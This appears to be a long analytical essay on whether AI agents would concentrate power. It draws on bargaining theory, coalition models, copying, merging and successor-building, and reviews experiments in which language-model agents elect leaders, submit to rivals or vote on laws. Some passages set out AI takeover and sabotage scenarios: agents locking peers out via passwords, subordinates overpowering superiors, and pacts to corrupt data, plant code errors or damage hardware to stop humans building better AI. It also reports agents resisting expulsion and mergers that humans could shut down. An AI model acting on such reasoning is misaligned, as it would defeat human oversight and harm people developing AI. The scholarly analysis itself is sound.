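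Some disputes shift power because the disputed thing is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon adds that this can cause a war only if the smallest possible concession changes the odds abruptly. Two AI agents could divide computing power into small amounts and adjust the shares as they went. They couldn't do this with the only administrator password to a shared system, because whichever agent had it could lock the other out.

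Delegation can shift power in a similar way. An agent that gives a task to a peer may also have to share passwords, contacts and knowledge of how the work is done. Hendrycks points to company departments that make the rest of the firm depend on them, and to trusted subordinates who overthrow political leaders. He thinks AI agents with delegated tasks may have similar incentives to undermine or overpower the agents above them. This can be much easier than an open fight, since the subordinate starts with access that its superior gave it.

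Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, traces preventive attacks, first strikes and fights over sources of power to the same mechanism: large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Slantchev adds a different cause, the resources used to keep the peace. Suppose two agents divide 100 units in each of ten rounds, but each must use 15 units a round to guard against the other. That leaves 700 of the 1,000 units to share. One fight at the start would destroy 20 units but end the need for guards, leaving 980 for the winner. An agent with a 70% chance of winning expects 686 units from fighting, and its rival expects 294. Peace can't give both agents that much, because they have only 700 units to share.

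### Coalitions that hold together

When there are three or more agents, one that tries to take over may face several others at once. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, studied which alliances last when nobody can enforce an agreement to share power. In the simplest version of their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest for good. Each member wants above all to survive. If it can survive in more than one alliance, it prefers the one where it holds the largest share of power.

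Three agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 can all survive, even though any two could expel the third. After an expulsion, the stronger of the remaining two would hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel its partner. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join. The three agents therefore form a self-enforcing coalition, an alliance in which no winning subgroup can profit by expelling the rest.

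If a fourth agent enters with a power of 10, the original three expel it. They have a combined power of 12 and can expect to survive together once the newcomer has gone. If two of them sided with the newcomer against the third, it could expel them both afterwards, because it is stronger than any two of them combined. A newcomer with a power of 13 is stronger than all three combined and expels them.

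| Powers in the group | Agents that remain |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

The last row shows that even the strongest member of a stable group can lose its place when a weaker agent arrives. The agent of power 5 was safe before the newcomer arrived, but the agents of power 3 and 4 can now form a stable trio with the newcomer, and each has a larger share of the power in that trio than in any other stable alliance open to it.

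A group of agents with almost equal strength can also shrink. A group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and then survive together. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes above one are 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each one more than double the last. A group of a hundred would therefore shrink to 63, with no single ruler, and the 37 expelled agents would lose all their power.

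The model keeps each agent's power fixed. Suppose instead that in the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, the strongest agent is about to grow from 5 to 8, which will let it expel the other two. They could stop it now with their combined power of 7, but the agent of power 3 would then be left alone with a stronger partner and lose its place anyway. It has nothing to gain by helping, so the strongest agent can keep growing until it rules alone.

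A reliable way to make promises would solve that problem, but it could also help a small clique take over. The agents of power 3 and 4 don't trust each other enough to expel the agent of power 5 when it isn't growing. If they could bind themselves with programs that each could read, they could expel it even then, and rule together safely.

### The league against a would-be dominator

The trio that expels the agent of power 10 behaves like the reverse dominance hierarchy that Christopher Boehm described in human groups, where people unite against a domineering individual. Hendrycks contrasts this behavior with that of capuchin monkeys, among which the strongest male eats first and chooses his mates. People who unite in this way may still want power for themselves. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Harold Schneider, who observed that all men seek to rule, but "if they cannot rule they prefer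 to be equal".

In Boehm's account, weapons help weaker individuals resist a stronger one because they narrow the differences in strength. In the coalition model, an agent of power 10 rules alone over agents of power 1, 2 and 3, which have only 6 between them. If every agent gains a weapon worth 5, the powers become 6, 7, 8 and 15, and the three weaker agents, with 21 between them, can expel the strongest. For AI agents, a comparable weapon might be the ability to shut down a peer or cancel its passwords.

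Hendrycks proposes an AI Leviathan that would use such an alliance against selfish AI agents and agents directed by malicious people. He wants developers to start early on building the technical means for agents with different goals to cooperate openly. He cites the internet as a warning, because its designers neglected security at the start and others spent decades patching it.

He doubts this would work well. Wealth and power are often long-tailed, with a few members holding far more than everyone else. If each agent is half as strong as the one above it, the top agent is stronger than all the others combined, however many there are. Weapons may not offset this advantage, because highly robust AI systems may have few weaknesses to attack. The members of a league also face a public goods game of their own, since all of them benefit from restraining a dominator but each would rather leave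 it to the others.

A successful league also concentrates power. In the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest agent begins with 45% of the power. After the others expel it, the strongest remaining agent has 42%. But if the three survivors act together, their league holds 100% and can overrule any outsider as easily as it defeated the agent of power 10. Hendrycks lists power concentration, collusion and systemic failure among the dangers, but he considers it plausible that one dominant AI would be more dangerous than many AIs that want different things.

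A league also has less reason to protect members that contribute little. Hendrycks raises this problem for humans, who may not have much to offer advanced AIs, but it applies equally to weak AI agents. In the coalition model, an agent remains a member only while the others need it to keep the alliance stable.

### Whether rivals settle down or strike first

The need for such a league depends on how often agents would try to dominate their peers. One answer is that they would rarely try, because creatures able to harm each other usually have more to gain from doing something else. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. People keep bees for honey and pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. AI agents with different goals might likewise trade with, avoid or ignore each other. Greater ability needn't change this, since it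 makes an agent better at trading and finding resources elsewhere as well as at attacking.

These examples are weaker evidence about AI agents than they seem. They include only relationships that exist today, which leaves out species that others have already driven to extinction. Most pairs of species also need different resources, whereas agents in the same data centre may need the same processors. And coexistence doesn't imply equality. For example, a beekeeper who treats a hive well still decides where it stands and how much honey to take.

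Even a few aggressive agents would also be enough to make false the premise that agents won't seize control. Hendrycks argues that an agent willing to break rules when nobody will catch it has more options than one that never breaks them, and will tend to perform better. Competing companies would then adopt more such agents, even if other developers had built agents that would leave their peers alone.

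The opposite view is that rival AIs would be under pressure to attack before they fell behind. Suppose one agent wants all the world's metal for paper clips and another wants it for pencils. New competitors keep arriving, including updated versions of existing systems with slightly different goals. Waiting makes an agent stronger but also leaves it with more rivals to beat.

In a rough model, an agent's chance of coming out on top is the chance that its attack would work divided by the number of contenders, itself included. With an 8% chance that the attack works and four contenders, that is 2%. If the attack's chance of working doubles each month while the number of contenders grows by half, next month's figure is 16% ÷ 6 = 2.7%, and the agent should wait. If the attack's chance of working grows by half while the number of contenders doubles, the figure is 12% ÷ 8 = 1.5%, and the agent does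 better to attack now. A weak agent that is falling behind can therefore have more reason to attack early than a strong one.

But this only compares attacking now with attacking later. An agent that values every unit equally would rather get 5 of 100 units by agreement than take a 2% chance of getting all 100. The makers of paper clips and pencils could divide the metal. Concluding that they will fight requires a reason to think no agreement would hold, such as a large advantage from striking first.

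Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers and no effective sheriff. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can prove that he won't shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in other repeated games, but it doesn't work here because a dead victim can't retaliate.

Two equally strong agents could be in the same position. They share 100 units, and a fight destroys 20. If one strikes first, it has a 90% chance of winning, while if both strike at once, each has an even chance. The average payoffs to one agent are:

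| | Other waits | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 50 | 8 |
| **You strike** | 72 | 40 |

Striking is better whatever the other agent does, so both strike and get 40 instead of 50. If a first strike succeeded only 60% of the time, it would yield 48, so an agent that expected its rival to wait would do better to wait too and get 50. Below a success rate of 62.5%, the agents mainly need to reassure each other. Fearon thinks two states could easily do this by talking. It might be harder for a thousand agents, any one of which could start a fight if it became convinced an attack was coming.

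He doubts that the extreme case, where no peaceful division can hold, explains actual wars. European leaders in 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides can rely on.

Whether AI agents would stay on the safe side of that threshold depends partly on secrecy. An agent that could take over a rival's accounts before anyone noticed might succeed far more than 62.5% of the time, and the other agents might never learn whom to punish. If every agent's actions appear in a log that the others can read and none can alter, they have a chance to notice an attack being prepared and unite while they are still stronger than the attacker.

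Speed matters because bargaining and forming a league both take time. An agent that gains an advantage slowly can compensate its rivals as it grows, and they can watch what it does with its new strength. If it gains the same advantage suddenly, they may have to choose between attacking before they know its intentions and accepting whatever terms it offers later.

Relative strength matters most when one agent approaches the combined power of the others. Among near equals, an attack is risky, and even the winner may be left too weak to resist the agents that stayed out of the fight. An agent stronger than all the others combined risks much less by attacking. It may still leave them alone because it has little use for what they own or because they are worth more to it as trading partners. But if its goals or needs change, the others cannot stop it from taking control.

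## Copies, mergers and successors: how AI agents differ from human rivals

Unlike Hobbes's subjects or Fearon's states, an AI agent with enough computing power might be able to copy itself, because its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are stored in a file. Two agents might also merge, or build a stronger successor to pursue their goals. These possibilities change both what an agent loses by following another and how one agent can become more powerful than the rest.

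### When the leader is a copy

The risk that a leader and follower have different goals may be much lower when an AI agent follows its own copy than when one human follows another.

Suppose copy A asks copy B to stop its work and help. Helping delays B's own task by 1 hour and saves A 3 hours. If both care only about finishing a shared project, B should obey, because the project gains a net 2 hours. If each cares only about its own task, B should refuse. If B cares partly about A's task, it values an hour saved there at some fraction *w* of an hour saved on its own. B should then obey if 3 × *w* is more than 1, which means *w* is more than one third.

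Salib gives a reason to expect a low *w* even among exact copies. In training, a model learns little from a reward that its own actions barely affect, so rewarding it for the paper clips it makes itself works much better than rewarding it for every paper clip made in the world. Salib therefore expects models to acquire goals that refer to themselves, such as bending as much metal as possible with their own machines, and copies with such goals would compete with each other. This is less certain for language-model agents, because a developer can reward a team of them for a joint result or instruct them all to work on a shared project.

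Copies can also predict each other. Suppose an agent in the disk-space dilemma, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, thinks there is a probability *p* that its copy will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then yields 3 × *p* on average, and defecting yields 5 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4 × *p*. Cooperating is better if *p* is above five sevenths, about 71%. This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about what its copy will do. An agent that counts only the effects of its choice would still defect, since choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

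So near-identical copies, such as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, may be able to act together without one of them ruling the others. But an outsider facing a thousand agents that reliably make the same choices is in effect facing one large opponent.

Copies are also easy to change all at once. A developer can retrain a model slightly and send the new version to a million copies, whereas a political leader has to persuade a million followers or their officers. An agent that gained control of the update system would control every copy that accepted the update, without having to persuade any of them.

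### Growth by copying

An agent's influence can grow through copying, without anyone giving up or seizing power. Suppose there are ten lineages, each consisting of all the copies descended from one agent, and each starts with 10 copies. One lineage doubles every month, while the other nine each grow by 50% a month.

| Month | Copies in the fastest lineage | Copies in each other lineage | Fastest lineage's share of all copies |
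|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 6 | 640 | 114 | 38% |
| 12 | 40,960 | 1,297 | 78% |

After a year, each of the slower lineages has about 130 times as many copies as it started with, but all nine together make up less than a quarter of the total.

Copies need processors, so if the supply is fixed, one lineage can grow only while another shrinks. It can do this without attacking the others. If data centres rent to the highest bidder, a lineage that earns more from each processor can outbid the others whenever a lease ends. An agent that loses its processors this way stops running, even though no other agent gave it an order or broke into its accounts.

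Extra copies help only if there is work to divide among them, so ten copies won't write a short program ten times as fast as one. The gains could still be large. Salib warns that people could imitate a superintelligence by running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely. But he also notes that large organisations often act in ways that don't match their members' goals, and the same could happen to a large lineage.

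No single attack can destroy a lineage with copies in many data centres, which weakens Hobbes's assumption of rough equality. In the coalition model, a lineage with more than half of the group's power could expel everyone else if its copies acted together. But if each copy wanted credit only for its own work, the majority might split into rivals as soon as it had expelled the others.

### Merging two goals into one

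AI agents with different goals could merge into a single agent that pursues a compromise goal. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an internet mailing list, compared two AIs with two companies. The companies can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those problems but adds others, since the managers of a large firm may not do what its owners want. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because a merged agent whose only goal was the agreed compromise would have no competing interests of its own.

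A standard way to write down the compromise comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Give each agent's utility function a weight, and have the merged agent maximise the weighted sum:

*w*₁ × *U*₁ + *w*₂ × *U*₂

Small differences in the weights can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the paper-clip maker and the steel collector merge, with 100 tonnes of metal between them. Each assigns a value of 1 to every tonne used the way it wants. If the clip maker's values get a weight of 0.6 and the steel collector's get 0.4, a tonne of clips adds 0.6 to the merged agent's utility and a tonne of stockpiled steel adds 0.4. The merged agent therefore turns all the metal into clips, and the steel collector gets nothing despite having 40% of the weight. The outcome would be less extreme if each extra tonne added less utility than the one before. For example, if utility rose with the square root of the tonnage,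 the same weights would put about 69 tonnes into clips and 31 into the stockpile.

An agent that foresaw the first result would agree to the merger only if it expected to do no better outside it. The weights therefore depend partly on what each agent could get without a deal, so differences in strength affect the contract even when both sides sign it willingly.

### Why the weights move

Harsanyi's rule keeps the weights fixed. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that two parties with different beliefs can do better than they would with fixed weights. He wrote about people, companies or countries that jointly build a machine to act for them, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who the parties are.

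Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. He proved that any such policy must judge each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and must change the weights as the machine makes observations:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what the machine has observed

Suppose two agents merge with equal weights. One gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1 to 4.

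Both agents want this clause in the contract because each expects more from it than from a fixed half of the weight. The first thinks it has an 80% chance of ending with four fifths of the weight and a 20% chance of ending with one fifth, so it expects 68% on average. The second thinks the event is unlikely, so it gives itself the same odds and also expects 68%, though the two estimates can't both be right.

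In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will give a cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake, each gets 20. If they in effect bet on the color, with the robot giving the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights can offer them both this much.

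In the cake example, the agents settle only one bet, and the loser gets no cake. A merged agent that keeps observing the world keeps settling bets, and their effects multiply. If the agents disagree in the same way about a series of independent events, one gives each event a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If 0.8 is correct, eight events happen and two don't in a typical run of ten. The weights are then 4⁸ to 4², or 4,096 to 1, in favor of the agent that was right. The other agent's goal has almost no influence, although it entered the merger as an equal and nobody broke the contract.

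This result counts against the claim that power won't concentrate among agents that guard their interests. Each agent agreed to the clause because it expected to serve its own goal better that way. Once the bet has gone badly, the losing agent can't withdraw as a trading partner could, because it no longer exists as a separate agent.

Critch's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, but two careful agents might not stay in that position for long. If one knew that the other had seen relevant evidence, it would revise its own estimate, and when both give the same probabilities, the weights don't change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case of Critch's rule in which the parties have the same beliefs. Critch suggests that a less informed party might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for information. This trade would avoid some bad bets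 but give the better-informed party more control from the start.

He lists other gaps too. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not guarantee fairness. The parties may lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. In his model, the machine is clearly separate from its surroundings, an assumption he considers highly inappropriate for a machine that others may copy or simulate.

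Another difficulty is that an agent may be able to influence the events it bets on. If it kept some resources outside the merger, it could predict a shortage of processors, cause one, and gain the extra weight.

### Whether AI systems would unite

Dai's message considered two AIs, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, partly because humans can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky the stronger claim that all such systems would naturally merge into one, and calls it implausible. AIs that remained separate would still compete, and competition could limit what any of them did.

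But AIs could gang up on outsiders without merging. European colonial powers fought one another repeatedly and still divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves. They only had to agree on whom to exclude. Strong AI agents could do the same to weak ones while remaining rivals in everything else.

A view between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's is that AIs will vary in how well they can coordinate. If that ability improves gradually, power should also concentrate gradually, and people would have time to notice and intervene. In the meantime, agents of very unequal power can live under the same laws, since even the strong usually lose less by going to court than by fighting. A few agents that cooperate unusually well needn't bring down the whole system, just as a close-knit company doesn't.

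However, gradual change can end with AIs acting as one agent. It gives others a warning, but they must still be strong enough to act on it. The argument from law has a similar weakness. Fearon's range of peaceful deals shifts with relative strength, so the strong could keep rewriting the law in their own favour while everyone continued to prefer it to war.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one agent can read another and trust what it reads. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate more cheaply and on a larger scale than people, for example by combining their utility functions. This is easy to imagine for agents whose goals are written as formulas, but a trained model's goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. The programs in Tennenholtz's proof could check each other because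 they were a few lines long. An AI that read another's weights might learn about as much about its goals as a person learns about someone's intentions from a brain scan.

Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires superintelligences to have largely solved this problem. Hanson's doubts are easiest to defend if the problem remains hard. On the gradual view, agents get better at solving it slowly and unevenly, so those with simple or well-understood designs might be able to make binding agreements long before the rest.

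An agent could try to get around the problem by letting a rival run a copy of it in many test situations, although the copy might recognise a test and behave well. The two agents could also build the merged agent together, each checking every step, and then transfer their resources to it. Neither would have to interpret the other's weights, but both would have to understand the new agent's weights and be sure that the other side would hand over everything it promised.

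Even perfect verification would leave them to settle the terms, and an agent could also use it to make a convincing threat.

Some designs may rule out a merger. A developer might build one agent to let people shut it down or change its goals, while its rival has no such feature. The rival would then reject a merged agent that people could shut down, and a merged agent that they couldn't shut down would violate the first agent's design. The agents that merge most easily might therefore be those with the fewest commitments to anyone else.

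### Why an agent might refuse to build a successor

Salib doubts that an AI could be confident of giving any powerful new AI the right goal. He was writing about self-improvement, but a merged agent is also a new AI that needs the right goal, so if he is right, agents should be reluctant to merge.

He also argues that a maker and its successor may learn different things even from the same objective function, which scores their behaviour in training. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

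Suppose that an AI trained to make paper clips earned its rewards by bending metal and came to value bending. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the measure used to train them both, but its maker would see it as a powerful rival that wastes metal on casting. To prevent this, the maker would have to find its own learned goal among its weights and install it in the successor, which requires an understanding of trained models that human researchers lack.

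Rewriting itself is no safer for an AI. Readers commenting on a shorter version of the paper suggested that an AI could improve itself in small steps, test each one, and keep a backup. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would have no reason to restore the backup.

Salib expects an AI to hold off building a successor if it can recognise the danger before it can align the successor, that is, reliably give it the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger will probably come first, because most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

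AI agents may have little say in whether their successors are built. People decide which models to train, and an agent that follows instructions might help build its successor because somebody told it to. Salib accepts that humans may go ahead anyway.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposing view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Both sides describe the gamble that Hobbes's subjects faced, except that the ruler doesn't exist yet. An agent that can achieve 10 alone, 100 with a faithful successor and nothing with an unfaithful one should build a successor if the chance that it will be faithful is above 10%. Salib could answer that the chance is far lower, because he thinks producing a capable, aligned AI by luck would be extraordinarily unlikely. But competition reduces the chance the agent needs. If a rival is about to build its own successor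 and leave the agent with 2 instead of 10, any chance above 2% is enough.

Salib's critics also pointed out that an AI has safer ways to become more capable. It could move to faster processors, learn more about the world, use narrow AI tools, or run more copies of itself. The copies could delete themselves after each task and make no further copies, which would leave them little time to develop goals of their own. An AI might use these methods to become clever enough to prove that a deeper change was safe. Salib answered that such improvements are less likely to transform an AI's abilities, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones are harmless. Even a very large increase in speed could change what an AI finds worth doing.

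His reply defends the argument about successors, but power could still concentrate through copying. An agent that refuses to build anything cleverer than itself can still make thousands of copies. In the growth example, the fastest lineage reached 78% without improving its model. The main obstacle is self-referring goals, as Salib points out, though temporary copies with shared instructions might get around it.

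One agent may build a successor even if most refuse. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent that goes ahead may be the one that most overestimates its ability to control the successor.

Salib thinks AIs could agree not to build successors. At first, only a few AIs might be able to build them, those AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, and each could partly predict what an exact copy of itself would do. He adds that cooperating may be easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI that prefers not to build as long as no others do needs only to be confident that they won't. But AIs are easy to copy, so it is harder to rely on there being only a few, and he grants that inspection works only if one AI can understand another's code.

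A pact like this could itself concentrate power. Salib suggests its members might also stop humans from building better AIs, by corrupting data, planting errors in code or damaging hardware. They would have a reason to, because people usually stop running old models once they have better ones. The members would then control who could build advanced AI, and newcomers could not overtake them.

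## Experiments: do agents hand authority to a peer?

An agent may refuse to hand over control even when it has good reason to do so. Since 2024, researchers have given language-model agents the chance to vote for a leader, surrender to a stronger peer, or leave work to others, and some agents did each of these. How much this counts against the premise that AI systems won't cede control depends on what the agents gave up and how strongly their instructions encouraged it.

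### Voting for a teammate

In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave teams of three or five agents chores in a simulated home, such as washing dishes or preparing afternoon tea. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama2-70B, which are all old models now. Each agent had a limited view of the home, so the agents had to share what they found. Without a leader, they sent repetitive messages and got in each other's way.

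When the researchers named one agent as leader, teams of three finished about 10% sooner with GPT-3.5 and 5% sooner with GPT-4, averaged over 20 runs. Only the GPT-3.5 gain was statistically significant.

The researchers also asked three GPT-4 agents to choose their own leader, with a new vote about every nine time steps. They concluded that the agents were "generally not power-seeking" because they often voted for a teammate. One agent reasoned that Agent 2 should lead because it had found an item they needed, but in most cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a vote was reasoned or random. An agent choosing at random from a team of three would vote for a teammate two thirds of the time, so frequent votes for teammates are weak evidence that the agents weren't power-seeking. The GPT-3.5 agents ignored the request to hold an election, and the researchers thought the model's safety training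 was probably the reason.

Teams that elected leaders finished sooner than teams with one fixed leader, but they exchanged many more messages. This result and the GPT-3.5 one come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Neither would be significant on a two-sided test.

These agents had little reason to refuse, because they shared one goal, the leader got no extra reward, and a new vote always came soon. Theory predicts the least resistance to delegation under these conditions.

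### Surrendering for good

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave their agents more to lose. Nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent, or donate, though none ever donated. Farming produced a random amount of food between zero and the agent's units of land, so 10 units of land yielded 5 on average. The researchers assigned each agent its own levels of strength, aggressiveness and greed, and told them all to be self-centred.

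An agent under attack had to resist or concede. If agent A fought agent B, the simulation set A's chance of winning at

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

Equally strong agents each had a 50% chance of winning, and an agent stronger by one unit had a 73% chance. The winner gained food or land, along with social status.

If the agent conceded, the robber became its superior under a permanent contract. The superior could then take the subordinate's food or land at will, and the software didn't let the subordinate refuse. In return, the superior was supposed to protect the subordinate from other robbers. These terms of submission are close to those Hobbes described.

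Dai and colleagues ran the basic version four times, and each time all the agents ended up under a single ruler. In the run they describe in detail, this happened on day 21. Robbery made up more than 60% of actions early in that run, then declined as agents conceded, while farming and trade increased.

The outcome depended heavily on memory. Agents normally remembered the last 30 events that involved them. When the researchers cut their memory to a single day, a sole ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, though elsewhere the paper describes these groups as failing to produce one. Agents with short memories kept making risky attacks until they ran out of resources.

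The researchers also varied how randomly the model chose its words, and counted agents with less random output as more intelligent. These agents robbed and resisted more, which delayed or prevented the rise of a sole ruler. At one setting, they only robbed and resisted. At the most random setting, agents chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party" and "inherit". These results are poor evidence that more capable agents would refuse to submit, because all the agents ran on the same model. Changing the group size to 5 or 15 made little difference.

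The instructions are the main reason to doubt that the agents chose submission for themselves. Dai and colleagues told each agent under attack to weigh its desire for glory and its chance of winning against its desire for peace. They also told it that resisting would stop being the correct option only after many defeats by the same robber. The agents could therefore have reached Hobbes's conclusion by following a rule the researchers had written. The rule may also explain the memory result, since an agent that remembers only one day can't count its past defeats.

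The permanence of the contract also contributed much to this result, because an agent that gave in once could not become free again. If an agent has a 90% chance of resisting each robbery, its chance of still being free after 20 robberies is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A group could therefore end up with very few free members even if all of them usually fought back.

### Electing a leader for a shared lake

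In *Artificial Leviathan*, an agent could submit only to whoever was robbing it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents choose a leader while they managed a common-pool resource. Its 640 simulations used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of eight, and GPT-4.1 also in groups of 20.

The agents fished a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. In each cycle, every agent privately chose how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit. The simulation ran for up to six cycles but ended early if the stock fell too low.

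In the groups that held elections, four agents were candidates and the rest were voters. The researchers gave each candidate one of four personalities:

- **altruistic:** would sacrifice its own catch to help others
- **prosocial:** wanted everyone to do well
- **individualistic:** cared only about its own catch
- **competitive:** wanted to catch more than the others

Each candidate wrote a fishing policy, and the candidate with the most votes led the group for that cycle. Voters usually preferred altruistic or prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

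The table gives average results for groups that the researchers told to be honest.

| Model and group size | Total catch without a leader (tons) | Total catch with an elected leader (tons) | Cycles survived without a leader | Cycles survived with an elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 118 | 179 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 153 | 178 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 114 | 213 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
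| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 100 | 161 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% across all their simulations. These figures look high, since the study's averages for eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction give gains of about 43% and 58% if each counts equally.

The benefit also varied a lot. Gemini groups survived almost to the end even without a leader, but they caught much less than with one. When the researchers allowed agents to hide their reasoning and manipulate information, elected leaders barely helped the eight-agent GPT-4.1 groups, which caught 133 tons instead of 127 and survived no longer.

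A good permanent leader could do better than an elected one. Honest GPT-4o groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught 221 tons on average, compared with 179 for groups that held elections. But elections let a group avoid being stuck with a bad leader. Groups with a fixed competitive leader usually collapsed after a single cycle.

But the voters gave up very little control. Each agent still chose its own catch and did not have to follow the winning policy. The published averages include the leaders' catches but do not measure how closely the voters followed the policy they had chosen. The losing candidates also remained influential. In groups with one candidate of each type, other agents mentioned competitive candidates, or invited them to speak, about as often as prosocial ones, with no statistically significant difference.

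Another weakness of the comparison is that half the members of an eight-agent group with elections had one of the special personalities, while leaderless groups had none. Some of these agents took very little. In one set of GPT-4.1 groups, for example, altruistic candidates caught only about 2 tons each per cycle, when a full lake could sustain an average of about 6 tons per agent. Groups with elections may have lasted longer partly because of this restraint, whether or not anyone followed the leader.

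### Binding votes

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. Any agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. If a majority approved, the law took effect automatically and applied in later rounds. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents, or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

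The agents often chose to restrict themselves. Of their 2,171 proposals, 47% were catch limits, and they passed 35% of those. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. Each figure comes from only 40 runs, and the difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The agents ceded control to rules the group had approved rather than to a leader, but they gave up more of it than Faulkner's voters did, because they couldn't ignore a limit once it had passed.

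The agents were much less willing to let the group decide who could stay. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for exactly four agents. The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all versions, they passed only 1.6% of expulsion laws when a preview named the agent who would be expelled.

This looks like the limited grant of power that Locke described. However, the agents' refusal depended on when they would lose their place. Rehm showed agents different versions of a law from an earlier run. They approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time when it would do so in a later round. The difference remained when agents saw the full program, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. An agent that refuses to give up its place in the group now may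 therefore still vote for a rule that takes it away later.

### Leaving work to others

An agent can also give up influence by stepping aside. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents, using eight models and more than 25,000 task runs. The tasks included reviewing a program's security and settling a dispute between a company's executives.

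Dochkina describes four main protocols, which are rules for who acts when and what each agent can see.

| Protocol | How the group works | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work at the same time | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or abstains | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the roles they intend to take, read the announcements, and make a final choice | 0.510 |
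| Shared | All agents choose at once, using a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

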